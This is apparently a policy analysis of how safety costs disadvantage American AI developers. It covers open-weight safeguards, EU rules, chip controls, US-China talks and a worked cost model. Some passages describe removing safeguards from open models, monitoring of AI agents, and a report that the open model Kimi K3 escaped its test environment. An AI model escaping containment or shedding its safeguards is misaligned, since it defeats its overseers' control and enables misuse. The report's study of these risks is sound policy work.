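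Some critics think that even a well-designed test would achieve little. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main obstacles to making biological weapons are laboratory skills, materials and equipment, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules American developers face. The first argument supports screening orders for dangerous genetic material in addition to testing models, and it applies less to hacking, which needs no laboratory. The second applies to every domestic rule, because foreign developers don't have to follow it.

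### Safeguards that survive changes to the weights

An open model could pass the harder test if its developer built in safeguards that others couldn't easily remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, in which an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed answered a question about making poliovirus, though the answer may not have been good enough to use.

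Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

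That is a very small alignment tax, and filtering suits open models well because the developer does it once and every copy benefits, including those on private machines. A common rule requiring such filtering would put little burden on developers and would reduce the danger on all three routes, at least for the models it covered.

The experiment had two limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than the best open models of 2026. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge that paying customers want.

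In his statement, Amodei points to more recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which he says may make open models safer. He presents this work as promising but not yet a full solution. Until someone shows that such methods hold up in a frontier model, regulators should assume that determined users can undo most built-in protection.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

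MacCarthy argues that most people who want an open model would use a repository such as Hugging Face or rent machines from a cloud company, and that American law can reach both. If a model failed its safety assessment, the government could order those companies not to offer it. MacCarthy compares this with laws against other illegal goods, which make a trade unattractive to ordinary people and businesses even though they don't eliminate it.

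The comparison works better for businesses than for attackers. A bank won't use a model its lawyers call illegal, so a ban on hosting could keep careful developers from losing the bank's business to such a model. A criminal group needs only one copy, and some copies will be abroad or already on private disks. MacCarthy recognizes that offshore facilities are the main gap and wants an agreement with China to close it.

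A lighter rule could require hosts to screen requests. Suppose a closed developer spends $1 on safety for each unit of work, and hosts of an open model spend nothing. If the law made every domestic host spend 20 cents per unit on screening, the closed developer's penalty against them would fall from $1 to 80 cents, and no domestic host could undercut another by skipping the screening. But the closed developer would still face a $1 penalty against customers' private copies, and the rule might encourage more customers to run their own.

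Duties on deployers, the businesses that use a model, would also apply to private copies. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that safety depends on everything around an AI agent, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, and not just on whether its weights are open. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face makes a similar point in Hall's article. A law could require any company that runs a powerful agent to isolate it from systems it doesn't need and to record what it does.

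Such a rule would cost users of open and closed models about the same, so it would put neither kind at much of a new disadvantage. It would also address accidents, which happen with both. MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3, an open model, escaped its test environment much as closed models have, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems. Duties on deployers would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because people planning an attack won't keep the logs the government requires.

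### Paying for safer American open models

If customers will use open models anyway, a government could try to make safer ones available. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade with the leading American developers, who want an antitrust safe harbor so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation of their models. Congress would grant it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

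The schedule matters because American companies currently publish open models irregularly, so other businesses struggle to plan around them. Under the proposal, a customer who left Claude or GPT for a cheaper model could choose an American one that had passed an evaluation. This could cost the developers a lot, though. If a company earns $2 billion a year from its older models and the open releases take half of those sales, the safe harbor has to be worth at least $1 billion a year to make up for the loss. Most of the race would also continue, because the open releases would come later than the company's best closed models, whereas in Gan's model all research is published immediately.

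Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the government pay developers instead. It would promise a fixed sum to any American developer that delivered an open model meeting set standards for performance and safety. Open developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a product anyone can download will be profitable. A guaranteed payment would help them attract investment and could also cover their safety costs. Hedlin thinks the program would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be more than 60 times the combined budgets of the safety research programs described earlier.

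Hedlin also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to customize a model or run it themselves. More broadly, Hedlin argues that the United States has the talent and computing power to invent lasting safeguards and could share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also expects safety talks to go better if both countries have frontier open models that an agreement would cover.

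Both plans depend on the evaluation. If a model can qualify with safeguards that its users can remove, taxpayers or the public will have paid for safety that may not last once the model is downloaded. The examiner would have to test altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and refuse models that became too dangerous. A strict examiner might then reject the most capable models, which customers would be most likely to choose over Chinese alternatives.

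Hedlin's third idea is for closed developers to sell distillation rights, so that American open developers could legally train on the outputs of the best models. A closed developer would earn something from a rival that now pays it nothing. The contract could also require the buyer to filter its training data and pass a test before publishing. Without such terms, the sale would spread the closed model's abilities without its monitoring.

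## Extending the rules to foreign developers

An American legislature can keep a Shanghai developer's untested model off the American market, regulate the data centers that run it, or restrict the chips the developer needs, but it can't make the developer run a safety test. How much of a disadvantage American developers still face depends on which of these a rule targets: market access, data centers, or chips.

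### Four points of attachment

Developer A from the first example spends $1 on screening for each $10 of work, and its foreign rival C doesn't screen. The table shows A's penalty against C, in dollars, when the United States attaches a rule at each point. The last row assumes that A screens voluntarily, because a limit on chips doesn't require anyone to screen.

| Rule attaches to | Paid service at home | Paid service in a third country | Downloaded copy at home |
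|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sale | 0 | 0 if A stops screening there, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Hosting | 0 against domestic hosts, 1 against foreign ones | 1 | 1 |
| Supply of chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A country's rule on AI development covers everything a domestic developer makes, wherever it is sold, and can apply before release. The rule doesn't cover developers that build their systems abroad, so the domestic developer has the same competitive disadvantage against them in foreign markets as at home.

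A rule on sale, or market-access rule, covers C's American customers too. New York's registration duty is partly a rule of this kind, because it covers deployment as well as development. As worded, it would require a Chinese company with enough training compute and revenue to register before serving New Yorkers. In Brazil, which an American rule doesn't cover, A could switch off its screening to match C's price. That would remove the competitive penalty but leave Brazilians with two unscreened products. If the safety work is part of training, however, A can't switch it off for one country.

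A hosting rule applies to anyone who runs a model on domestic machines, including a cloud company that rents out access to a foreign developer's open-weight model. The developer can still serve Americans from its own machines abroad, and the rule places no duties on a competing host in Brazil.

American chip controls have the widest reach because they still apply to the hardware in third countries. They don't cover developers using Chinese or smuggled chips, or any model that already exists. A chip shortage may make C slower or more expensive, which offsets A's penalty, but C still spends nothing on safety and has no more reason to screen than before.

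### How the EU binds foreign developers

The EU's AI Act is the main market-access rule for frontier models. Article 2 applies it to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore have the same duties as the French developer Mistral for models of the same kind.

A developer outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the European Commission's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the Commission why. This gives officials someone to contact in their own jurisdiction, although the representative can't change the model.

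The Commission can impose the fines described earlier, demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. In December 2026 it had held the power to fine these developers for only four months, too short a time to show how a Chinese company would respond. Collecting a fine should be fairly easy from a company with European offices and customers, but a company that only uploads weights may have neither.

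A foreign developer can also leave the European market. Suppose compliance costs $15 million a year and the developer keeps half its revenue there as profit before that cost. It stays only if it sells more than $30 million a year in Europe. The EU therefore has most influence over companies that already earn a lot in Europe, and very little over one that gives its model away.

Some companies have withheld models from the EU. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though the dispute was largely about privacy law. Tencent, a Chinese company, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from its licenses for some Hunyuan models. This may limit Tencent's legal exposure, but it doesn't stop Europeans from downloading the models.

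Chinese developers have complied with some foreign rules and resisted others. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores that February and restored it in April with a revised privacy policy. Italy's competition authority later closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers. These changes were inexpensive, and none of them involved tests for dangerous capabilities. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but no large Chinese developer had.

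If a foreign developer complies, the benefit can spread beyond Europe. A company that has to meet a strict standard in a large market may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. For AI, this should work best for safeguards built in during training, such as filtered data, since a developer can apply other safeguards, such as screening, to European customers alone.

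### What carbon pricing shows about leakage

Governments have faced the same problem with carbon. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions competes with foreign steelmakers that don't, so production and its emissions may move abroad. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase in foreign emissions divided by the reduction at home. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and foreign plants emit 14 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 14 percent.

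Branger and Quirion (2014) found the same average when they combined 25 studies, most of which simulated a future policy. With a charge on imports, the average fell to 6 percent. Studies of past policies disagree. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) found no evidence that companies had moved emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries with binding climate targets imported about 8 percent more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them. The multinationals study is a weak test of what a full carbon price would do, because European manufacturers received many of their emission allowances free in the years it covers.

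This record is evidence against the claim that any domestic rule will drive customers to foreign suppliers. But steel plants take years to build and steel is expensive to ship, while a business can often change AI suppliers in days. Leakage could therefore be much higher in AI, and nobody seems to have measured it.

A rule can reduce total risk even if regulated developers lose some customers. Suppose 100 customers each create 5 units of risk, and a rule cuts this to 1 unit for those who stay with regulated developers. If 14 customers leave for a rival whose product creates 10 units each, total risk falls from 500 to 226, compared with 100 if nobody had left. The rule increases total risk only if at least 45 customers leave. This threshold would be lower if the customers most likely to leave were also the most dangerous, which is plausible for people who dislike safeguards.

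### A border charge for models

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, whose charging period began in January 2026, applies to imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer. The importer declares the emissions from making the goods and buys certificates at a price tied to the EU's own carbon price. It can deduct any carbon price that the producer already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European price is 80 euros a tonne, and the foreign producer paid 20. Once the charge applies in full, in 2034, the importer will owe

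$$2 \times (80 - 20) = 120 \text{ euros}$$

Under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, steel importers owe less until European steelmakers stop receiving free allowances. The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then keep the money. But the mechanism doesn't refund carbon costs on European exports, so a European steelmaker selling in Brazil is still at a disadvantage.

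A similar charge on AI would make C pay for the safety work it had skipped, with a deduction for any tests it had already done. This could work for paid services because the EU already collects value-added tax from foreign companies that sell digital services to Europeans, so it has a way to identify the seller and the amount of the sale.

Charges are much harder to impose on downloaded model weights. Every tonne of imported steel passes through customs with a declared weight and a named importer, but a model can enter a country once, for free, and then be copied without limit. That leaves no price to tax and no good record of how much anyone uses a private copy.

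Officials would also need to put a figure on the safety work a foreign developer had skipped. Inspectors can measure the fuel that a steel plant burns, and the EU can assign default emissions to a producer that supplies no data, but safety has no equivalent unit. A government could charge for a missing test, since tests have known prices, but a developer that paid the charge could still sell a dangerous model. For the most serious risks, refusing market access makes more sense than imposing a charge.

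### Chip controls

The United States has stronger control over chips than over foreign models. Its newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing limits on chip exports. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

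According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes certain American-owned buyers. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

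"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data center or a linked group. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. They could train the distilled model described earlier, which takes $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, in about five weeks. The rule should therefore hinder frontier training on rented chips much more than the copying that lets a rival skip most development costs.

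Enforcement depends on data centers knowing their customers. Under a Federal Register notice (2026) from January, applicants for a chip license have to show that the buyer screens its remote users, list remote users with links to China and several other countries, and have an independent laboratory check each shipment. A license could in principle also require the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Chip controls would then directly raise the rival's safety costs as well as slow it down.

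That would work only if Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under license, but Chinese companies have ordered few while they build their own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks they are probably many years behind. If so, the United States will have leverage for years, though each Chinese advance in chipmaking will reduce it.

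Controls on the models themselves have worked less well. According to Lawfare, the June order against Anthropic was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic shut the two models down for everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Two days later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The release shows how readily governments in third countries can use Chinese weights, though it doesn't show that the order drove anyone away, since a city can't build a model in two days. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

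Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at chokepoints, which are stages that nearly everyone has to pass through and few companies control. Advanced chips fit this description well, large foreign data centers fit it less well because more companies own them, and published weights don't fit it at all. The November rule follows this pattern by tightening control of chips and computing services and formally removing a 2025 export category for model weights that the government had already stopped enforcing.

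Skeptics think even the chip controls can do little more than delay China. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks they can slow Chinese progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and would combine targeted controls with domestic investment. Just Security likewise says that controls can cause delay but can't determine who leads once open models and their users have spread worldwide. For a safety rule, delay may be enough. If a two-month test shortens A's lead by two months, a control that delays C by two months restores it, as long as C can't make up the time some other way.

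### Warnings and bans

A government can also discourage or ban the use of foreign models. The mildest measures are warnings, such as Bessent's November remark that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices. These bans protect government data, but they affect few sales and don't apply to private businesses.

In July 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Like an order to hosts, a general ban would influence businesses more than attackers, and it would not help a careful developer's sales in Brazil.

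One argument for restricting open models is that they reduce the money available for better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against a version of this claim, in which open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. On this view, a free model that is nearly as good stops the leading companies from earning back what they spent. The argument is about returns on investment, and it applies equally to careless and careful American companies. In Gan's model, a smaller prize for winning makes the race safer, so someone worried mainly about safety could accept that open models discourage investment and welcome the result. Truth on the Market, much like the industry letter of July 2026, would keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. It would also drop export controls that don't achieve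 their aims.

The charge of protectionism is strongest when a ban depends on where a model comes from. At the prices in AISI's tests, a business that spends $10 million a year on GLM-5.2 would have to pay about $25 million for Claude Opus 4.6. If safety accounts for a tenth of the American price, it explains $2.5 million of the roughly $15 million difference. The ban would also shield the American developer from competition over the other $12.5 million, which has nothing to do with safety.

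A fairer rule would admit any model that passed the same test, whatever its origin. MacCarthy takes this position in Tech Policy Press and calls an outright ban on open models a terrible idea. If a Chinese model passes the test and still can't be sold, the rule is protecting domestic developers' revenue or addressing a different worry, such as spying or dependence on a foreign supplier.

Dependence on China's free models is a reasonable worry in its own right. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their spread to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms: a company gives away the weights, sells services around them and ends up with customers who can't easily leave. If that happens in many third countries, American rules on sale and hosting will lose influence there. A ban inside the United States wouldn't prevent this, but a cheap and safe American alternative might.

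### The agreements between Trump and Xi

If China bound its own developers to comparable safety rules, the competitive penalty for safety would disappear in third countries too, and the rules could stop a dangerous open model before anyone downloaded it. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. China might therefore restrict its most dangerous models for its own reasons, without a treaty.

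Formal talks have produced little that would bind a developer. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. In September both governments confirmed a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their published texts are nearly identical, although the American one uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

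Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China alert channel. Public statements also do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An alert might help contain an accident, but it would not penalize a company for skipping its safety tests.

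Trump soon refused to cooperate with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the refusal on October 2, along with the voluntary accord that six American technology leaders had signed. He had already said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

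The position softened a little before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Bessent also reported an agreement that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. That agreement binds armed forces, so it doesn't affect commercial competition.

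The exchange of testing methods matters most for levelling competition between American and Chinese developers. If the United States and China used the same test for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, each could accept the other's results, much as the EU's border charge credits a carbon price paid abroad. A shared method wouldn't require Chinese developers to run the test or act on a bad result. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss the exchange at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

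### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to pursue the compact, because its members include the United States, China and the EU, as well as Brazil, India and other countries where American and Chinese developers compete for customers. But G20 declarations aren't law, so the compact would change a developer's costs only if each government wrote it into its own rules. Independent checks would do the most to equalize safety work, provided governments agreed on who checks and what counts as passing. For now the compact is a proposal with no agreed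 text, and the Trump administration's dislike of strong regulation will make a demanding version hard to get.

### Checking compliance across borders

| Commitment | How another country could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with leaks and outside evidence | Companies can hide internal incidents |
| Publish only models that pass a test | Download open models and repeat the test | A failure comes to light after release |
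| Test closed models before sale | Shared examiners or access through the paid service | Trade secrets and blocked accounts |
| Limit the pace of research | Count chips and inspect what they run | Secret data centers and military secrecy |

Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. American and British government testers have already done this with Chinese models, and they can remove a model's refusals to see what it is able to do. Chinese officials have less access to closed American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer in mainland China. An agreement on release standards could therefore start with open-weight models, though a single violation would leave the weights in circulation permanently.

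A limit on research speed would do more to slow a race, but enforcing it would require inspectors inside data centers. The lists of remote users in American chip licenses are a modest start, but they don't cover data centers that run on Chinese chips.

A government that catches a violation also needs a way to respond. No court can fine China 3 percent of its revenue, but the United States could threaten to tighten the supply of chips after a breach, or offer to loosen it in return for inspections. American officials kept chip controls out of the September talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and then tightened them three days before the meeting in Shenzhen without asking for any safety commitment in exchange.

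## A worked calculation of the penalty that remains

Developers have published figures for some of the costs of safety, mainly the extra computing power that safeguards use. Outsiders still have to guess at others, such as the share of staff and chips devoted to safety. The published figures are enough to model a hypothetical American developer and apply four policies to it in turn: a common rule, public research, public chips and a purchasing preference.

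### Published costs

The best-documented penalty comes from filters that block dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a filter that increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, filtering took far less computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter whose first stage reads the guarded model's own internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second model that uses more. The system needs 3.5 percent as much computing power as the previous generation of filters. If that generation still added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the guarded model, the new one adds about 0.8 percent. The researchers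 ran it alongside real Claude traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. This is close to the concentrated spending that *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* recommends, though the filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Monitoring AI agents costs much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates the cost at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model). The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which advanced models use tools, and all tool use by the company's Astra model. The 20 percent therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's computing power, and the company says the figure varies substantially between workloads.

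Few companies say how long safety work has delayed them. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. It shifted some chips to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. There seems to be no public figure for how long a normal pre-release test takes.

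The share of staff and chips devoted to safety is just as hard to determine. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort companies' publications by title, but a company can publish most of its safety work and little of its product research. Safety's share of papers may therefore be far from its share of staff.

A filter with a low overall refusal rate could still block many queries from one profession. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that safeguards block security teams doing legitimate defensive work. The complaint is plausible, although Cisco sells security products and gives no rate.

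### The developer's costs

Developer A sells $50 billion of AI services a year, which is between the annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

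A spends $30 billion of this on computing power. Figures in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on computing power at about 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at almost 60 percent in the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion. A spends $18 billion of its $30 billion on research and $12 billion on serving customers, the same split that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025. A also spends an assumed $6 billion on staff.

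| A's safety cost | Yearly amount | Published basis | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: chips | $900 million | None | 5% of research computing power |
| Research: staff | $300 million | None | 5% of staff costs |
| Running: filters | $100 million | 0.8% of customer computing power, derived from Cunningham and colleagues | The older filter still adds about 24% |
| Running: monitoring | $900 million | 20% of monitored inference, from OpenAI | A monitors a quarter of its research computing power |
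| Lost capability | $25 million | 0.05% of queries, from Cunningham and colleagues | Every flagged query was a lost average sale |
| Delay | 2 months per model | Two-week pause, from OpenAI | Six weeks of testing |

The money comes to $2,225 million, or about 4.5 percent of sales. A pays the research cost once for each generation of models, which here means once a year. The lost-capability figure is probably too high for most customers, since some of the flagged queries were dangerous, and too low for the security teams that Talos describes.

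This example illustrates how the instruments combine. It doesn't forecast the result for any company, and several of its largest numbers are guesses.

### Adding the instruments one at a time

A has four rivals. B is an American developer of the same size, and D is an American firm below the law's threshold. C is a foreign developer that sells a closed model through its own service. H hosts other people's open-weight models. B, D and H start with no safety costs. We assume C runs a $100 million filter, because China's rules already require content reviews.

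All these figures assume that each rival is as large as A. Real foreign rivals are much smaller. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's total expenses at $312 million for the first half of 2025, so even a worldwide rule couldn't make a company of that size spend as much on safety research as A does.

The table shows the penalty, which is A's cost minus any subsidy and minus the rival's cost, in millions of dollars a year. Each row includes the policy instruments from the rows above it.

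| Instruments in place | B, domestic peer | D, below the threshold | C, foreign closed developer | H, open-weight host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,225 | 2,225 | 2,125 | 2,225 |
| Common domestic rule | 1,200 | 2,225 | 2,125 | 2,225 |
| Public research added | 600 | 1,175 | 1,075 | 1,175 |
| Public computing power added | 525 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Purchasing preference added | 525 | 850 | 750 | 850 |

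The rule makes every large American developer run the same filters and monitoring as A and test each model for two months. It is much stricter than the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. B now has the same running costs, delay and lost sales from refusals as A. But the rule doesn't require B to do research, so A still has a penalty of $1,200 million relative to B.

Public research funding then pays for half of A's safety research, which saves A $600 million a year. It is also assumed to halve the cost of monitoring, which saves A and B $450 million each. That reduction would be modest compared with filters, whose cost fell by more than 90 percent in about a year. The $600 million is less plausible, because the safety research programs described earlier have a combined budget of about $160 million for several years. Paying for A's research also adds nothing to total safety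 research, because it reduces A's penalty only to the extent that A stops paying for work it would have done anyway. Cheaper monitoring reduces the penalty without this drawback.

In the third step, the government lends 5,700 chips to A for safety research, slightly more than Isambard-AI has. At $3 per chip-hour, their use is worth $150 million a year. A moves half that number of its own chips from safety research to other work, so additionality is 50 percent and A gains $75 million a year. If A had moved none, the loan would have increased safety work more but left the penalty unchanged.

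Finally, the government prefers suppliers that meet the rule's standard. A and B each win an extra $500 million of public sales, which earns each $250 million in profit at a 50 percent margin. The preference doesn't change the gap between A and B, since both qualify. The $500 million is a generous assumption, since it is two and a half times the $200 million ceiling on each developer's entire 2025 agreement with the Defense Department. By the break-even formula, A would need almost $4.5 billion of extra public sales to cover all its original safety costs.

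The four instruments together remove about three-quarters of A's penalty against B and a little over 60 percent of its penalty against the others. The remaining penalty against D and H is 1.7 percent of A's sales.

### The penalty in months

A starts four months ahead of H, the average lag that Mantell and Stewart reported for open-weight models. Its lead over C is 3.6 months, because Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. Its six-month lead over D is an assumption.

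| Rival | A's lead with no safety delay | A delays alone | All four instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, domestic peer | Level | 2 months behind | Level |
| D, below the threshold | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| C, foreign closed developer | 3.6 months | 1.6 months | 1.6 months |
| H, open-weight host | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |

The rule brings A level with B again. The other three instruments change nothing in this table, because none of them shortens the test.

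The two-month delay is left out of A's total costs because its dollar value is too uncertain. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in a year, which is growth of about 10 percent a month. If A grew that fast and the delay set all of its growth back by two months, its annualized revenue would be about $8.5 billion lower. If customers waited for the new model instead, A would lose almost nothing. The upper figure is nearly four times all of A's other safety costs combined, so including it would make the total mostly a guess.

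### From running costs to lost sales

A can absorb its running costs or raise its prices to cover them. Before any mandate or subsidy applies, these costs are $1,000 million, or 2 percent of sales. The sales A would lose by raising prices 2 percent depend on price sensitivity, which is the percentage of sales lost for each 1 percent that A's price rises above its rivals'.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how sensitive demand for frontier models is to price. *State of AI* (2026), which analyzed 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that total demand responds little to price, but that hobbyists and automated developer pipelines strongly favor cheaper models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) likewise predicts that small developers will be very sensitive to price and that businesses that have built AI into their software will be much less so. Customers can also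 switch suppliers without using less AI, so demand for one company's models should be more sensitive to price than total demand is. The example assumes a value of 2 for one company's price sensitivity.

If A passes on its full running cost $K$, the sales it loses are

$$S = \varepsilon K(1 - bq)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price sensitivity, $b$ is the share of departing customers who would choose B, and $q$ is the share of A's safeguards that the rule makes B adopt. With $b$ assumed to be one half, A loses $2,000 million of sales when it acts alone and $1,000 million once the rule raises B's costs too. Cheaper monitoring reduces $K$ to $550 million and the lost sales to the same amount. These losses are what happens when A passes on its running costs, so they shouldn't be added to the penalties in the first table.

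The real effect may be smaller, because a company needn't recover the cost of monitoring internal research from each request. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson linked the 20 percent monitoring cost to such research. If A raised its prices only to pay for filters, it would lose $100 million of sales under the rule.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Before any policy instrument applies, A's running costs are $250 million a quarter.

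### Varying the rule, price sensitivity and the lead

The next table starts with all four instruments in place and changes one input at a time.

| Case | Sales lost per year | Position against B | Position against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $550 million | Level | 1.6 months ahead |
| Rule requires only disclosure | $1,100 million | 2 months behind | 1.6 months ahead |
| Rule requires half of A's safeguards and testing | $825 million | 1 month behind | 1.6 months ahead |
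| Rule requires four months of testing | $550 million | Level | 0.4 months behind |
| Price sensitivity of 0.5 | $138 million | Level | 1.6 months ahead |
| Price sensitivity of 5 | $1,375 million | Level | 1.6 months ahead |
| Lead over C of 52 days | $550 million | Level | 0.3 months behind |
| Lead over C of 6.5 months | $550 million | Level | 4.5 months ahead |

The 52-day lead is the smallest recent estimate, and the 6.5-month lead is the middle of the range that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for hacking ability.

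Lost sales vary tenfold with price sensitivity, but who is ahead never changes. A can also absorb the running cost instead of raising its prices, which caps the loss to its profits at $550 million a year, about 1 percent of sales. At a sensitivity of 5, absorbing the cost would be cheaper.

A's position against B depends on how strict the rule is. If the rule requires only disclosure, B can still launch two months earlier. A rule stricter than A's own practice doesn't help A against B, and it hurts A against C. Four months of required testing would use up the whole lead over C, but if the rule also applied to models sold in the United States, it could delay C's American launch by the same four months.

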